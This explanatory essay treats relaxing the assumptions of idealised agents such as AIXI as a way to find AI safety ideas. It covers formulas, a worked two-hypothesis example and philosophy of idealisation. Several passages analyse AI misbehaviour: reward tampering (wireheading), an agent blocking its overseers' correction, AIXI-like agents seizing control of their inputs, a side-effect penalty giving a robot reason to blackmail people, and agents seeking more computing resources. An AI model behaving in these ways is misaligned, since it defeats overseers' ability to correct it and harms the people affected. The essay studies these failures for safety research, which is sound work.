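# Relaxing the assumptions of idealised agents as a way to find AI safety ideas

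## The standard agent model and the assumptions it rests on

An idealised agent is a mathematical description of a decision-maker. It specifies exactly what the agent believes, what it aims for and how it chooses, but not whether anyone could build it. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, start with such an agent and pick an assumption that makes it easier to analyse but that real systems may violate. They remove or weaken that assumption and keep the other assumptions. If the altered agent fails in a specific way, the failure may suggest a new design.

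Much of this work starts from AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman, finds the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of different outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covers prediction when those probabilities are unknown.

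AIXI is a good starting point because it leaves so little unspecified. Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior beliefs open, while AIXI specifies nearly everything, so a question about what it would do has a definite answer in principle. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes the theory of AIXI as the central paradigm for research on the foundations of agency. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reads AIXI as a description of a very capable learner that leaves out the details of its algorithm, and concedes that neural networks easily outperform the working approximations of AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, justify using AIXI as a model of advanced systems partly on the grounds that large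 neural networks favour simple patterns.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment responds with a percept made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. A robot's action might be a limb movement, and its observation might be a camera image. A chess program's reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history $h_{<t} = a_1o_1r_1 \ldots a_{t-1}o_{t-1}r_{t-1}$ records every step before $t$.

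A policy $\pi$ assigns to every possible history an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. An environment $\nu$ assigns probabilities to the next percept, given a history and the latest action. Both may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most textbook reinforcement learning is narrower and uses Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the last action. Leike illustrates the need for a more general model with a supermarket shopper, who cannot see what is missing from the kitchen at home and has to remember it.

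The value of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. In the form that Ebtekar and Cohen use, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\, r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\, r_{t+2}+\cdots\ \big|\ h_{<t}\,\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward $s$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^s$ times as much as a reward now, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the total, so that a constant reward of 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5.

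### Building AIXI in three steps

An agent that knows its environment only has to calculate the best policy. AIXI's problem is harder, because it starts without knowing which environment it faces.

The first step is to list and weight the candidate environments, which for AIXI are all those that a computer program could simulate. A program $q$, run on a universal Turing machine $U$ (an abstract computer that can run any program), reads the agent's actions and prints percepts in reply. The universal prior gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Hutter presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. Some programs eventually stop printing, so the probabilities for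 the next percept can add up to less than 1.

Next comes learning. A Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses,

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu ,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$. After each percept it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, then rescales. A deterministic program faces a simpler test, since it either printed what the agent saw or drops out. According to Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, if a computable environment $\mu$ generates the percepts, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1. The result concerns the percepts that follow the actions the agent really takes. What would have followed other actions is another matter.

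Finally the agent has to act. It chooses the action with the highest expected value under the mixture, and plans ahead on the understanding that its later choices can depend on what it sees in the meantime. In its simplest version, with a finite lifetime and no discounting, the whole agent fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

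The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the output of machine $U$ when it runs program $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs whose output matches one complete sequence of observations and rewards, past and future. A program whose output disagrees with the past observations and rewards contributes nothing, which is how the agent learns from experience. The bracket holds the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the possible next observations and rewards, and each $\max$ selects the best action in reply. They alternate in chronological order, as in a game-tree search, because the agent will pick $a_{k+1}$ only after it has seen $o_k$ and $r_k$. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value.

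Leike showed that this nested formula does not always maximise expected reward, and made what he calls a minor correction, defining value recursively. The same idea is shorter to state in the discounted setting, where the agent follows $\pi^*_\xi$, a policy that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$, the value under the mixture.

### A two-hypothesis example

The mechanism is easy to see with two hypotheses instead of infinitely many. Suppose the agent gives the first a weight of 3/4 and the second a weight of 1/4. It has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. The rewards at each step are as follows.

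| | First hypothesis (weight 3/4) | Second hypothesis (weight 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action $b$ | 1 | 0 |

Choosing $a$ at every step is worth 0.5 whichever hypothesis is true. The alternative is to try $b$ once, keep it if it pays, and go back to $a$ if it does not. Under the first hypothesis this plan earns 1 at every step and has a value of 1. Under the second it earns 0 once and 0.5 from then on. Everything after the first step loses a factor of 0.9, so the value is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the plan is worth

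$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.45 = 0.8625 .$$

The agent tries $b$. If it had to stay with $b$ permanently, the choice would be worth 0.75. Being able to switch later adds 0.1125.

A single use of $b$ also shows which hypothesis is true. Action $a$ reveals nothing, because both hypotheses predict the same reward for it. The agent therefore explores when, and only when, it expects exploring to increase its reward. If the first hypothesis had started with a weight below 1/11, trying $b$ would have been worth less than 0.5. The agent would then have always chosen $a$, so its weights would never have changed and it would never have learned whether $b$ was better.

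An agent's regret is how much less value it obtains than a chosen comparison policy. If the second hypothesis is true, a policy that knew this would choose $a$ from the start and obtain 0.5. The agent obtains 0.45, so its regret is 0.05. If the first hypothesis is true, its regret is zero. The comparison policy need not be the best possible one. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with the best of several mentors, which are trusted humans or policies to which it sometimes hands over control. Over a long run, researchers add up the regret from each step and check whether the total grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it does, the average regret per step approaches zero.

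For pure prediction, regret has a simple bound. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) scores a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and compares a mixture with any one of its own hypotheses. The mixture gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that a hypothesis of weight $w$ gives it, so its regret relative to that hypothesis is at most $-\log w$, however long the sequence. For the second hypothesis above, which has weight 1/4, the bound is two bits.

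### What the model takes for granted

In this model, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward with every percept, and the agent maximises the total. The formula does not distinguish between reward earned by doing the intended task and reward obtained by tampering with the signal. Anyone who applies the model to a real system therefore assumes that the signal measures the intended task and that the agent cannot tamper with it. This assumption fails in wireheading, where the agent gains reward by controlling the signal instead of doing the task. Leike explains that the name refers to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains through a wire. He considers changing the reward mechanism the most efficient way for a sufficiently capable learner in the real world to obtain reward. In 2012, Hutter had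 guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its rewards, because doing so would lead to an early death and a small total reward. His argument assumes that wireheading is fatal, which does not follow from the formula.

Textbook reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, a condition called ergodicity. Video games satisfy it because a player who loses can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the reward it has lost. Hutter illustrates the problem with two environments. In each, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 at every step, or to "hell", with reward 0 at every step, but the action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. No policy does well in both, so an agent that acts cannot have a general guarantee like the one for predictors.

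AIXI does not assume that mistakes are reversible. Leike lists four common assumptions of reinforcement learning: the agent sees everything relevant, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can recover from mistakes, and the environment is computable. His general setting keeps only computability. But an agent whose hypotheses include traps may still fall into one. Its prior guides its exploration and, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. If we change the example so that under the second hypothesis one use of $b$ brings reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does next, trying $b$ is worth 0.75. That is still more than 0.5, so the agent takes the risk.

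A prior can also make an agent too fearful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that puts a great deal of weight on one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives it reward 0 for ever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against the threat, so its belief in the threat never weakens. The two-hypothesis example, with its original rewards, shows the same effect if half of the total weight moves to a third hypothesis, under which $a$ gives reward 0.5 as before and $b$ leads to reward 0 for ever. Trying $b$ is then worth about 0.43, so the agent stays with $a$ whichever hypothesis is true. The dogmatic prior is still universal in the technical sense, because it puts positive weight on every computable environment. Hutter had treated the choice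 of Turing machine as a minor matter, but Leike concludes from results like this one that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior.

The agent is also separate from its environment. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, while each keeps a private work tape that the other cannot access. Nothing in the environment can read or slow down the agent's computation, or rewrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "decoupled" agent because it has prior beliefs only about the environment and treats its own choice of policy as independent of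 that environment. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment that it models and acts on, as any agent running on a real computer is.

Realisability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The convergence of AIXI's predictions depends on it. Leike regards the assumption as rather weak, since the class of all computable environments is so large. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it, because treating computability as no restriction means assuming that nature produces only computable sequences, which is hard to evaluate. AIXI is also harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so a world that contains AIXI, or a record that includes AIXI's actions, lies outside the class that AIXI considers. Leike's point about size is fair for a lone agent facing a world that runs on simple laws, but it is much weaker once the world contains the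 agent itself or others like it.

The standard model assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power. No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, or even produce a series of guesses that is certain to settle on them, though Leike proved that a program can produce such a series for versions of AIXI arbitrarily close to optimal. Hutter defends the assumption by pointing out that it leaves some problems unsolved. Unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, because the rules already state the problem, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated that problem exactly. Leike adds that a learner with unlimited computing power still has to discover its environment and decide how much to explore.

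The last two assumptions are that the agent has complete preferences and that it maximises fully. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. AIXI's preferences are complete because it assigns every prospect a number. AIXI also maximises fully, over its whole lifetime or discounted future. In the example, it would still choose $b$ if the advantage were 0.0001 instead of 0.3625, and it has no threshold above which a result is good enough.

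These two assumptions matter for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to be corrected, modified or shut down by its overseers. The formula contains no term for what the overseers want. Suppose the first hypothesis is true and an overseer, for reasons the reward does not reflect, intends to move the agent from $b$ back to $a$. The correction would reduce the agent's value from 1 to 0.5. If another action could block the correction while reducing the value by less than 0.5, and the agent predicted this, the formula would select that action.

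### What AIXI shares with expected-utility theory

The other common base agent is the expected-utility maximiser, and several of AIXI's assumptions come from it. In a classic theorem, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles are complete and meet a few other consistency conditions, the agent behaves as though it assigned each outcome a utility and maximised expected utility. *Ideal agent*, a reference page by the research group Dovetail, stresses that the theorem describes only behaviour over a collection of separate choices, and leaves open how an agent works inside or how it acts over time.

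Expected utility theory and AIXI thus both assume complete preferences and full maximisation. Both also tacitly treat computation as effortless, because expected utility theory requires an agent to rank every gamble and ignores the effort this takes. AIXI adds a long horizon, which a single choice between gambles doesn't have. Neither theory assumes that mistakes are reversible.

Expected-utility theory and AIXI differ in what they require of an agent's beliefs. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, as Sterkenburg describes it, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and Bayesian updating but leaves the choice of prior open, whereas AIXI specifies the prior. AIXI also depends more on realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. If this assumption fails, an expected-utility maximiser may do badly without violating the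 theory, but AIXI loses its guarantee that it will learn.

Dovetail names three features built into AIXI: a strict separation of agent and environment, ideal Bayesian updating over all computable environments, and a reward that arrives as part of the observations. The third matters a good deal for safety. If an agent's utility function is instead defined over states of the world, the agent gains nothing from a reward signal it knows is false. An argument against complete preferences therefore applies to both base agents, whereas wireheading is a problem for AIXI by construction and for an expected-utility maximiser only if its utility depends on the signal.

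## What it means to relax an assumption

Researchers use "relax" for several different operations, some with opposite effects. Mathematicians usually relax a problem by dropping a constraint on the solution, which makes the problem easier, but relaxing an assumption of AIXI makes the analysis harder because the assumption was there to simplify it. The table distinguishes four of these operations.

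| Move | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a false assumption with a truer one | Let the environment alter the agent's program | The model covers situations that the base agent leaves out |
| Weaken an axiom of rationality | Allow incomplete preferences | The theory permits more kinds of agent |
| Approximate the same agent | Monte Carlo AIXI | A real computer can run a rough version |
| Drop a requirement of the research problem | Suppose the agent already knows what people value | Researchers can make a start |

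In the strict sense, relaxing an assumption means either replacing a false assumption or weakening an axiom. Each changes one simplifying assumption of the base agent and keeps the rest.

### Truer assumptions and weaker axioms

AIXI computes on a private tape that nothing in its environment can reach. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) accept that this separation has been a successful working hypothesis but compare it to dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. They warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or its computer. In earlier work, they let the environment modify the agent's source code. They then let it change the agent's memory, and after that they made the agent fully part of its environment.

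The old model is a special case of the new framework, in which the environment never interacts with the agent's code. Researchers can check the new framework by testing whether it gives the old results in that case, as it should. The philosopher Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, lists such checks among the uses of a model that scientists know to be incomplete.

Weakening an axiom widens the set of agents a theory covers. If we drop the requirement that preferences be complete, the theory still includes agents with complete preferences, but it also includes agents with gaps in theirs. Anything we can prove without the axiom holds for both groups. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs the axiom, so it does not cover the agents with gaps.

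The evidence for the two changes also differs. Observation confirms that something outside a computer can alter its memory. Observations of that kind cannot settle whether a rational agent must have complete preferences, so critics of the completeness axiom have to argue that an agent can violate it without coming to harm.

### Unbounded and unrealistic agents

Unbounded analysis means working out what a program would do if it had unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon did this for chess in 1950, when he described a program that plays perfectly by searching every legal continuation, though no computer could run it. It took 47 more years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

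The Alignment Forum's article on *unbounded analysis* points out that researchers also use the term "unbounded agent" for agents that are unrealistic in other ways. Such an agent may know its environment perfectly or be able to simulate all of it. The environment may stay unchanged while the agent computes each move. The agent may also be Cartesian, meaning that only its sensory inputs and motor outputs connect it to the environment. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, takes turns with its environment and is Cartesian, but it does not know its environment in advance. An ordinary chess program, by contrast, can run on a laptop, but it knows the rules perfectly, and in an untimed game the position does not change while it computes.

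The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between idealised models in physics that are physically impossible and those that are possible but unrealistic. A frictionless plane is physically impossible. A spring that oscillates perfectly in one dimension would break no physical law, although real springs always wobble a little. For idealised agents, unlimited computing power is like the frictionless plane. An environment that changes only after the agent acts is more like the spring, and correspondence chess is a real example.

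Approximating AIXI relaxes only the assumption of unlimited computing power. Joel Veness and colleagues published the best-known approximation, Monte Carlo AIXI, in 2011. It samples possible futures instead of summing over all of them, and averages over a much smaller family of models than the set of all programs. It still takes turns with an environment that cannot change its code, and maximises the reward signal. Since the aim is to do what AIXI would do, any difference in behaviour counts as an error. If AIXI would tamper with its reward in some situation, a good enough approximation would do so too.

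In practice, approximating an ideal agent with a smaller family of models makes realisability a stronger assumption, because the smaller family is less likely to contain the true environment. Limited computing power also gives the agent a motive that AIXI lacks. According to Hibbard (2014), an agent that approximates can pursue its goal better if it computes more accurately, so it will act to increase its computing resources. But it cannot properly evaluate the improvement, because it would have to work out what it would compute with resources it does not have, and in a real environment it must act before it could finish. Once an agent can enlarge its own computer, its hardware is part of the world it acts on, so a study of limited computing power can become a study of the boundary between agent and world.

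Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the question a researcher wanted to study. For example, an agent that can simulate a successor exactly can decide whether to build it without reasoning about whether to trust it. But exact simulation requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so this solution works only when the successor is weaker. The researcher then has to add the requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action.

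### Relaxing the research problem

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used what he calls problem relaxation while looking for a way to penalise an agent's side effects. Suppose a household robot might cause vases to break. If the penalty covers every broken vase, the robot will try to stop people from breaking vases. If it covers only breakages that count as the robot's fault, the robot has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases.

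Turner asked what he could assume that would make it tractable to define an agent's negative impact. He quickly found an answer when he assumed that someone could write down human preferences exactly, though assuming unlimited computing power or a perfect model of the world had not helped. Under that assumption, an agent's negative impact is the amount by which it reduces the ability to satisfy those preferences. Nobody has an exact description of human preferences, so he then dropped the assumption. His method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Turner has acknowledged that the method has loopholes.

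Turner first made the setting less realistic, which is problem relaxation. He then removed the unrealistic part and asked what could replace it, which is close to relaxing an assumption of an idealised agent. He had an advantage over someone who starts from AIXI, because he had introduced the assumption himself, for one purpose, and knew what depended on it. He advises researchers to leave some of the difficulty in place, and he does not expect problem relaxation to work on badly posed problems such as free will.

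John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, treats relaxation as a general method of planning in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. He calls a constraint slack if a planner can ignore it at first and easily satisfy it later, and taut if ignoring it is likely to ruin the plan. Someone flying home for the holidays can work out how to get to the airport later, but needs to book the flight early because turning up on 22 December without a ticket is likely to ruin the trip. Wentworth therefore recommends solving the hardest part first, unless the planner does not yet know which part that is.

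He suggests trying crude solutions to problems in an unfamiliar field and comparing how they fail. Suppose we want to put an object into orbit without a big rocket. A weather balloon and a very tall tower can both get it to the edge of space, but in both cases it falls back down because it lacks sideways speed. Sideways speed is therefore the taut constraint. Height is slack, since either method can provide it.

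Anyone who relaxes an assumption of AIXI must also choose which other assumptions to leave alone. The exact discount factor probably doesn't matter for most safety questions. The assumption that the agent is separate from its world seems to matter more, because a design that relies on it may need rebuilding once the agent can alter its own hardware. Wimsatt describes a bias that can distort this choice. When a model that explains a system by its parts fails, scientists tend to add detail to the parts, even if the mistake lies in their assumptions about the environment. For idealised agents, the equivalent would be to keep refining the decision rule when the problem comes from the agent's surroundings.

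### Whether assumptions come apart

Philosophers of science have long debated when a false assumption is acceptable. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that it comes in three types, each with its own justification. In Galilean idealisation, which Ernan McMullin described in 1985, scientists simplify so that they can calculate, and intend to put the details back later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that matter for the phenomenon, so more detail would not improve the explanation. In the third type, they use multiple models, each with different distortions.

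A researcher who relaxes one assumption of AIXI treats it as a Galilean idealisation, a temporary simplification to be corrected later. They treat the remaining assumptions as minimalist idealisations, as though correcting them would make little difference to the result. Usually nobody has checked this, so each relaxation relies on a guess about all the assumptions it keeps.

Wimsatt recommends comparing several models, looking for results that hold in all of them and using the disagreements to find which assumption a result depends on. For example, AIXI and the expected-utility maximiser both maximise, but only AIXI has to value the reward signal, so maximisation alone does not produce wireheading.

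Wimsatt's main condition for learning from a false model is that scientists can trace its errors to particular parts. His chief example is Alfred Sturtevant's 1913 map of genes on a fruit-fly chromosome, which Sturtevant made by measuring how often pairs of genes separated in inheritance. If genes $A$, $B$ and $C$ lie in that order along a line, and the chromosomes swap segments at most once between $A$ and $C$, the frequency for $A$ and $C$ should equal the frequency for $A$ and $B$ plus the frequency for $B$ and $C$. When the genes were far apart, the measured frequency for $A$ and $C$ was lower than this sum.

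The shortfall pointed to one assumption. If two swaps occur between a pair of genes, the second undoes the first and the observer counts none. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out what happens if swaps occur independently along the chromosome. The observed frequency $R$ then depends on the map distance $D$ as follows:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-e^{-2D}\right).$$

At a distance of 0.05, the single-swap rule predicts 5% and Haldane's formula predicts 4.8%, so the old assumption causes little error. At a distance of 0.5, they predict 50% and 32%. Haldane's assumption was also too simple, because one swap makes another nearby less likely. But geneticists now had two extremes, and the true value lay between them.

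Researchers hope for the same pattern with idealised agents, but the geneticists had measurements. With AIXI, the failure normally appears in a proof or a thought experiment, which shows exactly which premise produced it but not whether that premise matters in a real system.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that scientists can usually correct a model one assumption at a time. Working mainly from economics, they argue that the factors a model omits often depend on one another, so putting one back alters the others. Factors that are individually negligible may also matter together. Some assumptions exist only to make the mathematics work. These are hard to translate back into claims about real things, and removing one can stop the whole model from working.

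The most relevant example is Frank Knight's "rational economic man", a relative of the expected-utility maximiser, to whom Knight gave perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Relaxing that assumption means choosing what kind of ignorance to give him. Knight distinguished risk, which a probability distribution can describe, from genuine uncertainty, for which we have no distribution. He later added that a man with perfect foresight needs no intelligence and is really a slot machine, so a realistic version would also need the ability to reason, which the original lacked. AIXI is more realistic because it starts out ignorant and learns, but it represents all its ignorance with a single prior. Giving it what economists now call Knightian uncertainty would mean replacing that prior and rebuilding how it evaluates actions.

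Wimsatt thinks that piecemeal correction must be possible, because electrical engineers, car mechanics and pathologists all find faults in particular parts. Whether one of AIXI's assumptions can be relaxed on its own depends on the assumption. A researcher can replace full maximisation with a rule that accepts any good enough action and leave the agent's beliefs untouched. Replacing the reward signal with a utility function over states of the world is harder, because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts, and nothing in the formula identifies which part of a program represents the world. The assumption of a boundary between AIXI and its environment can't be relaxed on its own, because placing AIXI inside its world also breaks realisability.

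Knuuttila and Morgan also question the idea that correcting a model means returning to a fuller model that came before it. Scientists often start with a simple model instead of simplifying a complicated one. Hutter built AIXI this way, from decision theory and induction. He had no advanced AI system to use as a target system, the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* for the part of the world that a model represents. The designs that come from relaxing AIXI are therefore inventions, and we have to judge them as such. Making one assumption more realistic does not guarantee that the resulting agent will resemble any system that people build.

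### Two hard cases

A simplifying assumption is one that real systems may violate. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats any reward from $-L$ to 1 as possible, where $L$ is a large number, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The agent no longer assumes that rewards stay above 0, but this doesn't relax a simplifying assumption, because that belief was true and the designers could keep it true by setting the scale of the rewards.

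Ebtekar and Cohen also give an equivalent description, in which the agent imagines rewards between 0 and 1 as usual, and the designers compress the real rewards into the top of that range (0.99 to 1 for $L = 99$). The agent is then ordinary AIXI with a rescaled reward signal. Whether something is a relaxation should not depend on the units of reward, so the wider range is better classed as a design choice.

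It can still change behaviour a great deal. In the two-hypothesis example, trying action $b$ was worth 0.8625 and staying with $a$ was worth 0.5. Add a third hypothesis of weight $w$, under which $a$ still pays 0.5 but one use of $b$ brings the lowest imaginable reward, $m$, for ever. The original hypotheses share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. The agent then avoids $b$ if

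$$(1-w)\times 0.8625 + w\,m < 0.5 .$$

The third hypothesis needs a weight of more than 42% to deter the agent when $m = 0$, but a weight of 0.4% is enough when $m = -99$.

Giving the agent a human to defer to could be a relaxation or an addition, depending on where the human enters the model. One assumption of AIXI is that the agent chooses all of its actions. Researchers could relax this assumption by supposing, more realistically, that a person may take control, and then ask how the agent would respond.

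Ebtekar and Cohen instead add a rule that gives a mentor control at random moments and whenever the agent's estimate of future value falls too low. The rule sits outside the maximiser and depends on a mentor who is available and safe, which AIXI never needed. Their guarantees apply only where such a mentor exists. The design also adds a false assumption, because between handovers the agent maximises expected reward as if it would never hand over control.

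Both changes are therefore additions made in response to a relaxed assumption. If some mistakes can't be reversed, an agent that explores on its own may lose everything, so designers have a reason to make it wary of new situations and to let someone else explore instead.

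## The argument for working with idealised agents

The argument for studying agents that nobody can build has four premises:

1. If researchers cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they cannot say how to solve it with limited computing power.
2. When an agent has a complete specification, researchers can prove that it fails instead of only suspecting it.
3. The proof shows which assumption the failure depends on, and so where a new design could differ.
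4. Conclusions about idealised agents carry over to the AI systems that people build.

### Chess on an unlimited computer

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Mechanical Turk, which looked like a machine that played chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Edgar Allan Poe (1836) correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, and he thought he could prove it mathematically. He reasoned that a mechanism like Charles Babbage's calculating machine can do arithmetic because each step follows from the one before. But he thought no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence of movements.

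A chess machine needs only a fixed rule for replying to each position, but Poe was looking for a fixed course of play. The opponent's move is another input to the rule. Better gears would not have helped Poe, because he had misunderstood what a chess machine would have to do.

Shannon's exhaustive search, described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), is such a rule. The machine marks each finished game as a win, draw or loss and works backwards to find the best current move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives $10^{120}$. A machine checking a million continuations per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

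The reasoning behind the first premise is that any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a larger one. Anyone who can write a practical chess program can therefore also describe one that would play chess on an unlimited computer. Poe could not do this, so he could not have written a practical program either.

The premise allows for useful results before a general solution exists. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Explicit rules exist for that ending, so Torres y Quevedo did not need a theory of the whole game.

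The premise also fails if the extra computing power goes to an adversary. Most encryption works well against real eavesdroppers but would fail against one with unlimited computing power. Safety problems can have the same form, because the agent that people want to control is itself a computer. Even if overseers with limited computing power cannot control AIXI, whose computing power is unlimited, they may be able to control a weaker agent. The premise holds when only the problem solver gets the extra power, as in chess, where perfect play works against any opponent.

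Even then, it establishes only a necessary condition. Someone who has an unbounded solution may still not know how to build a practical one.

In chess, the unbounded solution helped. Shannon's practical program kept the same search but stopped it after a few moves and scored the resulting position with a rough formula. The formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and adjusted for features such as weak pawns. Shannon warned that the formula was meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly a queen ahead. Alan Turing still called the best algorithm's play "aimless" in 1953, according to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*. Programmers had to add ideas that are not part of exhaustive search before Deep Blue's victory in 1997. One was alpha–beta pruning, which lets a program stop examining a move once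 it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative already examined.

Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, went differently. A player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position. Engineers had already built a machine that used this rule to play perfectly. A machine could also play Nim perfectly by exhaustive search, but that method would not have led anyone to the rule.

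Unbounded solutions help with some problems more than others. AIXI has been less fruitful than Shannon's search, since neural networks easily outperform approximations of AIXI. For safety research, though, an unbounded agent's failures may be more useful than its successes. If an agent fails even with unlimited computing power, a faster computer will not fix the problem.

### Proof in place of suspicion

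Engineers usually check software by testing it or formally verifying it, and both methods require a particular system. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a third approach, which uses the mathematical structure of broad classes of future agents to work out how they would behave. They took the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can yet make. In 1959, for example, Richard Feynman argued from known physics that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

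Exploratory engineering in AI needs a model exact enough to reason about, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard consider AIXI the first such model of intelligent behaviour across many domains. An exact model also makes objections harder to evade. If a designer proposes an AI that "learns what people want" and a critic objects that it would manipulate them, the designer can always reply that the real system wouldn't work like that. Nobody can defend AIXI this way, because its formula fully specifies how it chooses actions. When Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that several classes of AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own inputs, anyone who disagreed had to find a mistake in the analysis or reject one of its assumptions.

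Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI itself from exploratory engineering because no computer could run it, and rely on finite variants instead. They also acknowledge that approximating AIXI may never lead to human-level AI. But their comparison with physics overstates how widely the method's results apply, because physical laws apply to every device, including ones nobody has imagined, while a theorem about AIXI-like agents applies only to agents that fit the definition.

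Their precedent for finding a safety problem this way is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, is not enough. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a service that can only read files can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it. The owner's program can detect the difference by trying to write to the file. The service could also hide information in its bill, or in how much it slows down the computer.

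Lampson's rule of total isolation forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This would stop the leaks, but he thought it impractical. He proposed instead that any untrusted program the service calls must also be confined, and that the customer must determine what goes into channels such as the bill.

Lampson's work shows that someone can identify a danger in a whole class of programs before anyone reports harm, which supports the idea of exploratory engineering. It is a weaker precedent for proof, because he justified his rules informally, found the leaks by thinking of examples, and doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He was also writing about the kind of computers his readers used, so they could test the leaks themselves.

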